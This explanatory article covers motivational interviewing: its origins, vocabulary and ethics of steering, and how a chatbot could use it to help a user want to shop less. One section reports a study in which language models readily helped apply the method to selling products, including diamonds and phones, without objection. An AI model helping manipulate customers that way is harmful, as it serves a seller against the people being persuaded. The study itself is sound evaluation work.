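# Motivational interviewing by chatbot as a way to help people want less

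## What motivational interviewing is

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style of counselling in which the counsellor helps a person find and voice their own reasons for change, instead of supplying reasons for them. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers. Counsellors, doctors, probation officers and sports coaches now use it for smoking, diet, exercise and much else, and developers have built chatbots that attempt the same kind of conversation. *The Mind and Heart When Helping* (Miller and Rollnick, 2023), the opening chapter of the current edition of the standard textbook, defines MI as "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth", meant to strengthen "their own motivation and commitment".

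### The problem of people who already know

Most people who keep up a harmful habit know about the harm. *Conversations about Change*, the opening chapter of the previous edition (Miller and Rollnick, 2013), gives the example of heart-attack survivors who understand that they should stop smoking. Such people usually feel torn between reasons to stop and reasons to continue. When a doctor or a spouse argues for stopping, the smoker tends to argue for continuing, in a reply that starts with "Yes, but". Miller and Rollnick call the helper's urge to put people right the "righting reflex".

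The reflex does harm because people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. A drinker who spends half an hour defending his drinking to a counsellor is also persuading himself. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* links this idea to two older theories in social psychology. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance describes the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they say and do. If the theories are right, the person with the habit should be the one arguing for change.

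Miller and Rollnick demonstrate the point in training with an exercise for two people. One names a change they have been putting off. The other explains why it matters, says how to do it and urges them to get on with it. The trainers estimate that perhaps one person in twenty finds this helpful, and most of the rest report feeling angry, defensive or powerless. The partner then starts again, this time giving no advice, asking five questions (such as "Why would you want to make this change?" and "How might you go about it?") and listening. People typically say that they felt understood and hopeful. These are workshop impressions and should not be relied on too heavily, but trials point the same way. *Motivational interviewing* (Rollnick, Butler and colleagues, 2010) cites a systematic review of 72 studies, 80% of which found that MI did better than traditional advice-giving.

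### Origins

Motivational interviewing grew out of a result that Miller did not expect. Miller (2023) recounts in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that he joined the University of New Mexico in 1976 and began running trials of behaviour therapies for alcohol problems. In one trial, three supervisors rated nine therapists on how closely they followed the prescribed procedures and on their empathy, meaning how accurately they understood what clients told them. The procedures worked equally well, whereas the therapists' empathy accounted for two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (a correlation of 0.82). Nine therapists are very few to support such a large correlation, but the result persuaded Miller that something in the relationship between therapist and client mattered.

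Miller took the finding to a clinic near Bergen, Norway, in 1982. The therapists there played their most difficult clients while he demonstrated how he would respond, and they kept interrupting to ask why he had chosen a particular question or picked up one remark and not the others. In answering, he stated rules that he had been following without noticing. He wrote them up as an informal discussion paper and posted it to a few colleagues, one of whom edited the journal *Behavioural Psychotherapy* and wanted to print it. Miller objected that he had no data, but the editor persisted, and in 1983 the journal published the paper as *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, the first account of the method.

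Stephen Rollnick, one of the paper's reviewers, went on to teach the method in Britain. He met Miller by chance in Sydney in 1989–90, and told him that he did not know whether he was doing the method right and that Miller should write more about it. They published the first edition of their textbook in 1991. Miller credits Rollnick with introducing the idea of resolving ambivalence, which has been central to MI ever since.

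Addiction treatment in the United States was often confrontational at the time. Counsellors regarded "denial" as part of the addict's character and tried to break it down. Miller came to think that much of the denial was a response to the counselling. He tested a gentler approach by offering drinkers a free check-up, with feedback on their results in an MI style, and those who took it cut their drinking compared with people on a waiting list. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, then randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups to compare a confrontational style of check-up with a client-centred one. Miller counts this trial among the experiments in which the counsellor's manner changed how much clients argued for and against changing.

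The client-centred style came from Carl Rogers, the psychologist who held that people change when a therapist offers them empathic understanding, unconditional positive regard and genuineness. Miller had learned it as a student from a teacher in Rogers's tradition, and *MI and Psychotherapy* (2012) describes MI as "a specific evolution of the person-centered approach". MI adds a direction, in that the counsellor has a particular change in mind, called the change goal, and gives more attention to what the client says in favour of it than to what they say against it.

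Researchers have tested whether MI's direction adds anything to listening alone. In one randomised trial that Miller reviews, Rogerian listening alone did no better than a control condition, while listening plus MI's directional techniques did. In two later trials, the group that received the full method and the group that received only listening had reached about the same point by the end of treatment, though in one of them the full method produced change sooner. So the direction helps, though perhaps only by speeding up change. It also draws most of the ethical criticism, since a counsellor who has an outcome in mind can steer the client towards it.

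### The working vocabulary

In MI, ambivalence means wanting both to change and to stay the same. For example, a smoker may worry about her cough and still look forward to her next cigarette. Miller and Rollnick treat ambivalence as a normal stage on the way to change, and also as the stage where people most often get stuck.

Change talk is anything the person says in favour of the change, such as "I need to cut down, I can't get up the stairs." Sustain talk is anything they say in favour of staying as they are, such as "It's the only break I get all day." The two often appear in the same sentence. MI practitioners use the balance between them as a practical measure of ambivalence, and it predicts to some degree whether the person will change. Sustain talk tends to be the better predictor when researchers compare the two directly. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein later persuaded Miller and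 Rollnick that change talk covers several kinds of speech act. Saying that you want to change, could change, have reason to or must is different from saying that you will.

A reflection is a statement that restates what the person said. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, imagine a client on a court-ordered programme who doubts that he can do everything the court wants. A simple reflection stays with what he said ("You are unsure if you can get everything done"), while a complex one names a feeling he did not mention ("You feel overwhelmed by all that is being asked of you"). The complex reflection is a guess, and the client may correct it.

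### Four processes and a "spirit"

Miller and Rollnick divide an MI conversation into four processes, which the current fourth edition of *Motivational Interviewing* calls tasks. Engaging means building enough trust for the person to talk openly. Focusing means agreeing on a goal for change. Evoking means asking and listening so that the person voices their own reasons for the change, and planning means working out how they will make it. Its chapter titles phrase the tasks as questions that the two people face together: "Can We Walk Together?", "Where Are We Going?", "Why Would You Go There?" and "How Will You Get There?"

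The order is flexible. Plans can come up early, goals can shift, and a counsellor who loses the client's trust has to go back and engage again. Evoking is the part most particular to MI, and it does not suit everyone. Miller reports studies in which MI delayed or reduced improvement among people who were already confident and ready to change. He attributes this to the counsellor using the wrong process. Someone who has decided to stop drinking needs help working out how to do it, and gains little from more questions about why.

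The "spirit" of MI is the attitude that Miller and Rollnick want counsellors to bring to these tasks. They added it after watching their early trainees, who had learned the techniques and were using them to trick clients into changing. "The words were there, but the music was wrong," Miller writes, and he blames the teaching. The two men first described the spirit in 1995 and have revised it in every edition since. It now has four elements:

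- Partnership: the counsellor knows about drinking or diet, the client knows about their own life, and the conversation needs both kinds of knowledge.
- Acceptance: the counsellor respects the person without judging or shaming them, which does not require agreeing with them.
- Compassion: the counsellor puts the client's well-being first. Miller and Rollnick mean a commitment here, and explicitly not a feeling of sympathy.
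- Empowerment: the counsellor assumes that the person already has much of the motivation and ability that the change requires, and supports their right to choose.

Compassion joined the list in 2013 because a salesman could use some of the same techniques for his own ends. In 2023, "empowerment" replaced "evocation", which meant drawing out the strengths a person already has. Miller calls the new term an expansion, from drawing out those strengths to helping people recognise and use them.

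### A definition that keeps moving

The principles have changed as well as the list of attitudes. The first edition set out five: express empathy, develop discrepancy (help the person notice the gap between how they live and what they value), avoid argumentation, roll with resistance (decline to fight the client's objections), and support self-efficacy (the person's belief that they can manage the change). The second edition had four. The third replaced the principles with the four processes. It also split up the idea of "resistance", most of which Miller and Rollnick had come to see as ordinary sustain talk.

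| Edition | People the book was about | Framework | Elements of the spirit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Those preparing to change an addictive behaviour | Five principles | Not yet described |
| 2002 | Those preparing for change | Four principles | Collaboration, evocation, autonomy |
| 2013 | Those changing | Four processes | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, evocation |
| 2023 | Those changing and growing | Four tasks | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, empowerment |

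Critics have questioned whether MI is a single method. *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025) discusses this criticism as made by Björk (2014) and by Atkinson and Woods (2017). Many trials of MI do not define it, most combine it with another treatment, and until recently there was no manual for MI on its own. Trials from 1993 and 2015 may therefore have tested rather different conversations under the same name, so a reader who combines the evidence for "MI" cannot be sure what method it describes.

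Forsberg and colleagues concede much of this, but they reply that some revisions followed from research. The clearest case is the attention to change talk and sustain talk, because studies had shown that counsellors influence the balance between the two and that the balance predicts behaviour. Other revisions, including the move from principles to processes, came without a stated reason. Forsberg and colleagues also point to influences outside the textbook that have kept the method consistent. One is a network of trainers that has shared materials and findings since the 1990s. Another is a pair of coding systems, the MISC and the MITI, that raters can use to score a recorded session for fidelity, or how closely the counsellor followed the method. But most researchers and clinics, they admit, have made little or no use of the coding systems, and nobody has established how high a counsellor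 must score before clients benefit.

Their more surprising argument is that standardising MI may weaken it. One meta-analysis found smaller effects where counsellors worked from a manual, and another found smaller effects in trials that measured fidelity. Miller once wrote the manual for a trial and trained and supervised the therapists himself, but found no effect on clients. Forsberg and colleagues suggest that manuals and rating scales may miss some of what skilled counsellors do. This is possible, but trials that measure fidelity may also be more rigorous in other ways, and may find smaller effects because the true effects are smaller than less rigorous trials report.

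The method's founder co-wrote the reply, so its concessions are more telling than its defence. The core of MI is stable. The client should voice the reasons for change, and the counsellor should listen well and selectively enough for that to happen. Beyond that core, "we used MI" is a weak description of what happened in a session. This matters more for chatbots than for human counsellors, because a chatbot's designers have to write down what it should do, and two teams working from different editions could build quite different chatbots.

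### Four meanings of "wanting less"

A person can want something less in at least four ways. A man who drinks wine every evening, for example, may find that his craving weakens. He may crave wine as much as ever but no longer think it does him any good. He may wish more strongly to be free of the desire, while still feeling it and enjoying the wine. Or he may drink less, whatever he feels or thinks about it. Any of these can happen without the others. People who give up cigarettes can crave them for years, and a craving can fade in someone who never decided to change.

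Miller and Rollnick designed MI to change behaviour through the person's own motivation. They write that in its early years it dealt with specific changes, often doing less of something harmful or more of something healthy. The psychiatric textbook chapter *Motivational Interviewing* quotes their 2013 technical definition, in which the method strengthens "personal motivation for and commitment to specific goals". This motivation differs from the wish to be free of a desire, though the two are easy to confuse. A drinker may resolve to cut down for the sake of his liver and not mind being fond of wine. If he says he wishes he did not want it so much, a counsellor would treat this as change talk and encourage it, but the method does not require it.

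His judgement of what drinking is worth could well shift too. Miller and Rollnick hold that speech shapes attitudes as well as expressing them, and a man who has listed his own reasons for drinking less may come to value alcohol less. Craving is the furthest from what the method was designed to change. The 2013 and 2023 definitions do not mention it, and none of the four processes works on it directly. Since 2013 the textbook has included inner changes, such as forgiving someone, among possible change goals, so a counsellor and client could in principle agree on "wanting it less" as the goal, though this would extend a method built to help people do less of something.

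## Choosing the goal and deciding whether to steer

A counsellor cannot draw out reasons for change, or tell change talk from sustain talk, until counsellor and client both know which change they are discussing. They settle this during focusing, the second of the four tasks. The counsellor also has to decide then whether to favour one outcome or leave the choice open.

The decision matters because clients can talk themselves into either side, and the counsellor's attention affects which side they talk about, whether or not the counsellor means it to. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) warns counsellors who want to stay neutral against listening more keenly to one side than the other. He cites a 1966 study in which Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Carl Rogers's counselling. Truax concluded that Rogers responded more favourably to some kinds of client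 statement than to others, although Rogers denied doing so.

### Equipoise and equanimity

Miller separates two attitudes that people might both call neutral. Equanimity is a balanced, unhurried manner in which the counsellor avoids pressing a view or playing the expert. It is part of the spirit of MI and applies in every session, even when the counsellor very much hopes a heroin user will stop. A counsellor can therefore steer with equanimity. Equipoise is a conscious decision not to steer the client towards either side of a particular choice, though the counsellor may still have a private opinion about what the client should do.

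Equipoise always concerns a particular choice. A counsellor might be neutral on whether a client should change jobs but not on whether he should drive home drunk. The question of equipoise therefore arises only once there is a possible change goal. If the counsellor decides to steer towards that goal, evoking and planning follow. If not, Miller and Rollnick provisionally hold that the conversation is no longer MI, because MI begins when the counsellor works strategically towards a change goal. Miller adds that the label matters less to him than doing the right thing for the client.

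He thinks he should not steer a client who is deciding whether to have children. He feels "a little more swayed" with a teenager who is wondering whether to use condoms. He is clear that he would steer a man who injects speedballs (heroin mixed with a stimulant), and he feels equally inclined to steer a drunk driver, a soldier who plays Russian roulette and a sex offender who is thinking about new victims.

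Miller's reasons for steering vary by case. The soldier endangers himself, while the driver and the sex offender endanger other people. In the speedball case, Miller also mentions that an addiction treatment centre expects its staff to steer. This is a weaker reason than the others, because an employer can expect the wrong thing.

The psychologist Theresa Moyers has suggested a common-sense check called the "waitress test". The counsellor imagines a waitress who works on her feet for ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, then asks whether she would accept the counsellor having no opinion about what this client does. She would probably accept neutrality about having children but be appalled by neutrality about drunk driving.

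The test works best for publicly funded counselling, where outsiders have an obvious stake in the result. It is less useful when a company pays for the conversation, since the company may want something bad for the client. It also catches only the mistake of staying neutral when one should steer. The waitress might approve of a counsellor talking a client into having children, but her approval would not make it right.

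### Decisional balance

For counsellors who choose equipoise, Miller recommends decisional balance. The client and counsellor go through the advantages and disadvantages of changing and of staying the same, often in a four-box grid. The counsellor gives both sides equal attention in every question, reflection, affirmation and summary. Benjamin Franklin described a simple version in a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley. He listed reasons for and against in two columns over several days and struck out those that cancelled each other. Irving Janis and Leon Mann developed a counselling version with a 16-cell grid in 1977 to help people make hard choices that they would not regret. UNC CFAR (2025), the AIDS research centre at the University of North Carolina, still recommends decisional balance to clinicians who want to counsel with neutrality.

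Other clinicians began to use the grid to encourage change, and Miller accepts some of the blame for the confusion. He and Gary Rose later reviewed the research they could find on decisional balance as an intervention. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, reports that the procedure either did nothing or weakened commitment among people who had not yet decided to change. It tended to strengthen commitment among those who had already decided, perhaps because they found themselves defending their choice. Miller thinks the first result is to be expected, since giving equal time to both sides of a person's ambivalence will probably leave that ambivalence unchanged.

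In *Lack of Effect for Decisional Balance as a Brief Motivational Intervention*, Collins and Carey (2005) randomly assigned 131 student drinkers to discuss the pros and cons with an interviewer for 30 minutes, to write them down, or to complete assessments only. Neither exercise had any effect on drinking after two weeks or six months. A year later, a trial by Carey and other colleagues with 509 heavy drinkers came closer to comparing decisional balance with MI. MI alone reduced drinking relative to the comparison groups, but MI with a decisional balance exercise did no better than the controls. The researchers observed that the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking.

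Something similar happened with smokers. In *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 82 college smokers who had no intention of quitting to a single session of either decisional balance (weighing the pros and cons) or health education. Afterwards, the decisional balance group rated the attractions of smoking more highly, while the health education group rated them lower (a difference of half a standard deviation). Both groups still cut down and tried to quit, with no significant difference between them.

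There is good evidence that decisional balance does not help undecided people change, but the evidence that it harms them is thinner. Krigel and colleagues compared it with health education, not full MI, and their smokers' behaviour did not suffer. In the trial with 509 drinkers, one version beat the controls and the other did not, which is weaker evidence than if one version had beaten the other. Miller and Rose found one study in which decisional balance did promote change among undecided people. The interviewer discussed both sides of drinking with students and then dwelt on their reasons to drink less, and Miller regards this second stage as essentially MI.

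These results also complicate the use of decisional balance as a way to stay neutral. If weighing both sides weakens an undecided person's commitment to change, then giving both sides equal attention does not affect them equally and may favour the habit. Miller also admits that there is "curiously little experimental evidence" that the procedure helps people to choose or spares them regret. It is also unclear how counsellors would know that they had stayed neutral. As Miller (2012) notes in *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"*, the client's failure to decide cannot be the test, because a good outcome would presumably be a decision that the client no longer feels torn about. The best argument for decisional balance at present is that it gives counsellors a procedure for trying not to favour either side.

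### Why the spirit of MI does not settle the goal

Miller leaves it to the counsellor to decide consciously when to steer. The spirit of MI requires both respect for the client's autonomy and compassion. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, argue that a practitioner cannot use either principle, or both together, to determine which goals are permissible. They begin with uses that look plainly wrong, such as advertising or getting migrants to go along with their own deportation, and ask which part of the spirit would rule them out.

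If respect for autonomy meant that a counsellor could steer a client towards any goal the client wants, and no other, it would permit too much and forbid too much. A bookmaker could use MI to encourage a thrill-seeking customer to place bets that might win a fortune but will probably lose a lot of money. Most people would be uneasy about this, even though the customer wants the thrill. On the other hand, Black and Forsberg think that a counsellor may steer a person with HIV towards telling partners who are at risk of infection, even if the person would prefer not to.

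A defender of MI could reply that respecting autonomy means leaving the decision with the client, whatever the client wanted at the start. This answers the HIV case, because a counsellor can steer towards disclosure and still accept a refusal. It does not answer the bookmaker case, because a bookmaker can also leave the decision to his customer.

Requiring compassion works better in the bookmaker's case, because Miller and Rollnick take compassion to exclude practising MI out of self-interest, and the bookmaker is after the customer's money. But a practitioner with no selfish motive can still be wrong about what is good for someone. Black and Forsberg imagine an oncologist who sincerely believes that another round of chemotherapy is in a patient's best interests and steers her towards it, despite strong reasons against it. Even if real compassion means aiming at what is actually best for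 the patient, so that the oncologist has failed at it, telling him to aim at what is best would not help, since he thinks he is already doing so.

The two principles can conflict. In a second version of the case, the oncologist is right that more chemotherapy would be best for the patient, but she has autonomously refused it. Compassion favours steering her towards consent, while respect for autonomy forbids it. The spirit of MI includes both principles and does not rank them. Many doctors would say that a competent patient's refusal must take priority, which is a sensible rule for decisions about one's own body. But as Black and Forsberg argue, that rule comes from medical ethics, not from MI. It would also need exceptions for choices that endanger other people.

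Black and Forsberg consider one more defence, that MI may be unable to succeed with a bad goal. Miller and Rollnick have written that it cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg think this condition is too weak, since the thrill-seeking gambler's bets fit his values well enough. They also doubt that MI depends on it, because selective attention to almost any remark may influence a person, so the technique may sometimes manipulate.

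They conclude that the justification for a goal has to come from outside the method. It depends on the expected benefit to the client and others, how far the conversation is likely to respect autonomy, the social and institutional setting, and the alternatives, including ordinary care and doing nothing. In their HIV cases, they favour steering towards disclosure when a partner is at risk of infection. When nobody is at risk and the question is whether to tell relatives, they generally favour decisional balance, since the client is the one who could suffer stigma or even violence as a result.

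Black and Forsberg do not want individual practitioners or institutions to make these judgements alone, whereas Miller relies on a counsellor's conscious choice. Their worry is more serious for chatbots, because the people who write a chatbot's instructions may decide once for everyone who uses it, while a counsellor can decide afresh with each client.

### The ban on selling

Miller and Rollnick set one firm limit, which is that the client's well-being has to be the reason for the conversation. After a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it persuade customers to buy, they responded in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that nobody should use MI to sell products or to get people to do "something that benefits the provider".

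Taken literally, the second half of the rule covers many providers, including clinics that charge by the session and developers of subscription apps, because both benefit when their clients keep coming. A more workable reading considers the provider's purpose. A clinic may charge for its work, but it may not choose the client's goal for the sake of the fee. On this reading, the rule would also cover a harmless or even useful product.

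In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, Kong and Moon (2025) tested whether language models would follow the rule. They asked five models to apply MI to selling ten products. Five were harmful to health, such as cigarettes and alcohol, and the five they called neutral were diamonds, water, phones, books and clothes. Three wordings for each product produced 150 responses, and two researchers judged whether each response refused the request or helped with it. The models also took a 22-item multiple-choice test on MI.

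| Model | MI knowledge score | Neutral products: refusals out of 15 | Same, with ethics prompt | Harmful products: refusals out of 15 | Same, with ethics prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 0 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 0 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77% | 0 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 77% | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

All five models helped to sell every neutral product, including clothes. Their refusals depended on how harmful the product was, while Miller and Rollnick's rule is about who benefits. Knowing about MI did not prevent this, since the model that scored highest on MI knowledge helped to sell diamonds as readily as the others.

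The "ethics prompt" in the table, which Kong and Moon call Chain-of-Ethic, instructs the model to reflect on the purpose and ethical use of MI before answering. With this prompt, refusals for neutral products rose from none to 33 out of 75, but the models still assisted with more than half of the requests. Every request broke the rule, so the experiment did not test whether the prompt would also make a model refuse legitimate MI.

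Kong and Moon then asked the models to judge whether each of the 150 responses was ethical. The best model, GPT-3.5, was right 56% of the time. Since 88 of the responses were unethical by the researchers' standard, a model that called everything unethical would have scored 59%. But the basic prompt did not mention Miller and Rollnick's rule, and many people who had never heard of the rule would see nothing wrong with advice on selling phones by listening to customers. When the prompt told the models to think about the ethics of MI, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43% to 81%, though one of the Llama models got worse.

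All five models are now old, and the experiment tested the advice they gave a would-be seller, not how they would treat a customer. Still, it suggests that developers need to write down whose interests a conversation may serve, rather than expect a model to infer this from its knowledge of MI.

### Turning "want less" into a goal

A client who tells a counsellor "I want to want less" has not yet named a change goal. Suppose the client adds, "I love having something new to wear." This is sustain talk if the goal is to buy fewer clothes, but irrelevant if the goal is to spend less on takeaways. Without a goal, the counsellor has no way to decide which remarks to explore, and may choose according to their own views about consumption.

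The counsellor can ask what the person wants less of and what would be different if they succeeded. The answer may be an action, such as buying clothes no more than twice a month, or an inner change, such as feeling less pull towards the shopping app when bored. A person who wants the inner change should not have to accept a spending limit instead just because a limit is easier to measure.

What a chatbot may do for a woman who buys clothes online most evenings depends on how the goal came about. Three versions of her case will be useful from here on.

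**She asks for help to want this less.** The chatbot may steer because she has chosen the direction herself. It should first ask what "less" would mean to her and agree on a specific goal with her before drawing out her reasons. Her request covers only the evening shopping, so it does not permit the chatbot to work on her drinking or her diet. As the bookmaker case shows, wanting a goal does not make it good for her. Here she would probably save money and free up her evenings, the risks are small, and she can stop at any time, so the goal looks easy to justify. It would be harder to justify if she said she wanted to shop less because her partner controlled what she wore.

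**She asks only for help with a budget.** Her goal is to keep to the budget, and the chatbot may help her do that. It may show her that clothes account for most of the overspending, because she needs to know this to budget. It may not use the conversation to weaken her liking for clothes. Asking "What worries you about your shopping?" would do that, because it invites change talk about a change she has not chosen. In *Motivational Interviewing*, a 1994 article on the ethics of the method, Miller wrote that the problem of motivation arises in cases like this, where the helper sees a need for change and the other person does not. He later observed that people are more uneasy about such influence when the person being influenced is unaware of it, as she would be.

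The waitress test gives the chatbot little reason to go further. Most taxpayers would consider a stranger's clothes shopping her own business, though they might feel differently if her children were going without meals. If the woman says she is unsure about the shopping, the chatbot can offer a decisional balance. It should tell her that the exercise is meant to help her make up her mind and may not help her cut down.

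**The operator picks the goal.** The operator is the organisation that runs the chatbot and writes its instructions. If a clothes shop wants the user to buy more, Miller and Rollnick's rule forbids it outright from using motivational interviewing. A bank that wants the user to buy less and put more into its savings accounts is in much the same position, even though the goal might be good for the user. The bank would need to show that it would choose the same goal if it had nothing to gain.

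A debt charity has a better claim, because its purpose is to help people in her situation. It should still state the goal at the start, and she should be able to decline it and still get help with her bills. People who walk into an addiction clinic know roughly what the staff will encourage, but people who open a general-purpose chatbot don't know what it will encourage, so an operator that has given the chatbot a goal needs to tell them.

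### Asking permission

Miller classes advice without permission, like confrontation, as inconsistent with MI. A chatbot should likewise ask permission before taking up a new goal. It should ask separately whether the person wants to discuss the subject and whether they want to be steered, because agreeing to the discussion doesn't imply agreeing to the steering.

With the budgeting customer, the chatbot might begin with the subject: "Most of the overspending this month was on clothes. Would you like to talk about the evening shopping, or carry on with the budget?" If she chooses the shopping, it can ask about direction: "Do you want help to buy less, or help to work out whether you want to?" It should use MI if she wants to buy less, and a decisional balance if she wants to work out whether she does. If the operator has chosen the goal, the chatbot should identify the operator when it asks: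 "A debt charity runs this service to help people spend less. Is that something you want to work on?"

Even a polite question puts some pressure on her, since it implies there may be a problem. If she says no, the chatbot should carry on with the budget and leave the subject alone unless she brings it up. A box she ticked when she signed up cannot replace these questions, because nobody had proposed a goal yet. If the goal changes, the chatbot needs to ask again.

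A chatbot should offer neutrality only if it can stay neutral. Black and Forsberg discuss end-of-life care, where practitioners may help a dying patient decide whether to tell their family. They think neutrality is usually right in such cases but takes more skill than steering. A practitioner who promises neutrality and then favours one side has misled the patient about what they agreed to. Black and Forsberg therefore argue that it may be better for a practitioner who cannot stay balanced to say openly which outcome they favour. Likewise, a chatbot should tell the shopper which way it is likely to lean, unless its developers have checked that it gives both sides equal attention.

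## Drawing out a person's own reasons for change

Once the shopper has settled on a goal and asked for help with it, the chatbot can begin drawing out her reasons for change. Counsellors use four basic skills for this and learn to recognise remarks worth following up.

### Open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries

Trainers call the four skills OARS, after their initials. An open question invites more than a yes or a no. To evoke change talk, the counsellor picks open questions that tend to draw it out, such as "What bothers you about the shopping?" "What do you enjoy about it?" is also open but invites sustain talk.

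Once a person has given a reason for change, Rutgers School of Public Health's *Ten Strategies for Evoking Change Talk* suggests that the counsellor ask for more detail or a recent example, how things were before the problem began, or what may happen if nothing changes. *Motivational Interviewing*, a guide for clinicians who treat pain, has them ask patients on oxycodone what concerns them about still taking it in six months. The Rutgers list also recommends asking about the good side of a habit and then the not-so-good side, though Miller's review of decisional balance gives little reason to do this with someone who is undecided.

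An affirmation names something the person has done or a strength they have shown, such as "You left your phone in the kitchen twice last week." It is more specific than "Well done!", which conveys only the counsellor's approval. Affirmations may do little to produce change talk directly. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports a turn-by-turn analysis of 66 sessions with people with schizophrenia. Nine times out of ten, patients responded to an affirmation, or to a reminder that the choice was theirs, with a neutral remark. Change talk usually came after questions and reflections about taking the medication.

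Even a reflection that misreads the person can help, according to a 2012 commentary, *Motivational Interviewing*, because people often clarify their thoughts by correcting it. It also warns that questions tend to follow the counsellor's interests, whereas reflections stay closer to the client's. But reflections can steer the conversation too. If a shopper says "I love the parcels, but I never have an evening to myself", she will probably say more about whichever half the counsellor reflects.

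A summary brings together several things the person has said. She may have mentioned her evenings, her money and her full wardrobe ten minutes apart, and the summary lets her hear them as one case for change. The counsellor also chooses which statements to include. *Effectiveness and feasibility of a motivational interviewing intake (MII) intervention*, a protocol for using MI on its own, describes the technical side of MI as behavioural reinforcement, in which the therapist reinforces statements that fit the client's own goals. This selective attention is why critics ask whether MI manipulates people.

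### Kinds of change talk

Counsellors sort change talk into seven kinds. The shopper might say:

- Desire: "I want my evenings back."
- Ability: "I could leave my phone in another room."
- Reasons: "Half of what I buy still has the tags on."
- Need: "I have to stop doing this."
- Commitment: "I'll turn the alerts off tonight."
- Activation: "I'm ready to try a week without it."
- Taking steps: "I deleted one of the apps yesterday."

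The initials spell DARN CAT. IRETA, an American organisation that trains addiction treatment workers, calls the first four kinds "preparatory" and the last three "mobilizing". According to the University of Washington's *Eliciting Change Talk*, preparatory statements suggest that a patient is still thinking about the change, while mobilizing statements suggest that they are ready to make a plan.

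The categories of change talk overlap. Bethea, in *Examples of Change Talk*, describes desire as a general wish without a specific reason, but "I want my evenings back" expresses a wish and hints at a reason. A counsellor would follow up the remark either way, so the overlap matters mainly to researchers who want to know which kind of talk predicts change.

Clinicians often learn that mobilising talk, such as stating a commitment, predicts change better than preparatory talk, such as giving reasons, as the Tasmanian Department of Health's *Tools for motivational interviewing* states. The claim dates to Paul Amrhein's 2003 study of drug users, in which commitment late in the session predicted how clients were doing a year later. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes conflicting evidence from Baer and colleagues, who analysed 54 recorded sessions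 with homeless adolescents who drank or used drugs and were not seeking treatment. Commitment language did not predict their outcomes, but giving reasons for change was associated with fewer days of drug use a month later. The adolescents seldom said that they could not or did not want to change (about 0.6 times in five minutes), but those who did were much less likely to abstain.

A shopper may say "I will" because she means it or because she wants the conversation to end, so a counsellor should probably treat it as a cue to start planning rather than as a prediction of what she will do.

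### The readiness ruler

The readiness ruler is a quick way to find out how ready someone is to change, and it also produces change talk. In a script from UNC School of Medicine (2025), clinicians ask the client how important the change is on a scale from 0 to 10, and then why they chose that number and not a slightly lower one. They ask about confidence in the same way.

Suppose the shopper rates the importance of her goal at 5. If the counsellor asks "Why a 5 and not a 2?", she has to explain why the change matters to her, which will be change talk. She will start defending the habit if the question is "Why a 5 and not an 8?", because she then has to explain why the change doesn't matter more. UNC CFAR credits the lower-number question with promoting change talk and advises clinicians not to spend long on the higher-number one. A safer way to discuss higher numbers is to ask what it would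 take to get her to a 6 or a 7, which invites ideas for solving the problem. The lower-number question doesn't work with someone who answers 0, but the counsellor then knows that there is little motivation to draw out yet.

Asking about importance and confidence separately is useful because they call for different conversations. Someone who rates importance at 9 and confidence at 2 has plenty of reasons to change and needs to find a step that looks possible. Someone with the opposite ratings feels able to change but does not see why they should.

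The confidence question needs care when the goal is to want something less. A handout from Guilford Press, which publishes Miller and Rollnick's textbook, words it as "How confident are you that if you decided to" make the change, "you could do it?" But people can't simply decide to want fewer clothes the way they can decide to buy fewer. The chatbot can ask a user how important it is to feel less pull towards an app, but it should ask about confidence only for something the user can decide to do, such as keeping their phone out of the living room. The 2012 commentary *Motivational Interviewing* also suggests asking people how much they dread giving a thing up. This question addresses desire more directly, though it may bring out sustain talk.

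### Giving information and moving to a plan

MI counsellors give information, but they ask questions before and after it. The commentary calls this "elicit-provide-elicit". The counsellor asks what the person already knows and whether they want to hear more, gives the information neutrally, and then asks what they make of it. Asking first saves people from hearing what they already know, and asking afterwards lets them decide what the information means for them, so that the counsellor does not turn it into an argument for change. This is especially useful for a chatbot because it can produce advice faster than anyone can read it.

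The commentary recommends checking whether someone is ready to plan by summarising what they have said and asking, "so where does that leave you?" If the person commits to a change, even a small one, they and the counsellor can work out how to make it. The counsellor can offer ideas as "action reflections", which turn something the person has mentioned into a possible step: "Leaving your phone in the kitchen worked last week, so that might be one option." Offering two or three options makes the person less likely to reject them outright.

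If the person answers each option with "Yes, but", the counsellor may have moved to planning too soon and can go back to the person's reasons for change. The options may also not suit them. People who arrive ready to change can start planning almost at once.

### A worked conversation

In this invented example, the shopper has asked the chatbot to help reduce her desire to shop in the evening. They have agreed that the goal is for her to feel less drawn to the shopping app after work.

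| Chatbot | Technique | Shopper | Kind of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You'd like to feel less pull towards the app in the evenings. What makes you want that?" | Simple reflection, then open question | "I want my evenings back. I sit down at eight and suddenly it's ten." | Desire and reason |
| "The time goes without your ever deciding to spend it that way." | Complex reflection | "Exactly. And half of what I buy still has the tags on. I do love it when a parcel comes, though." | Reason, then sustain talk |
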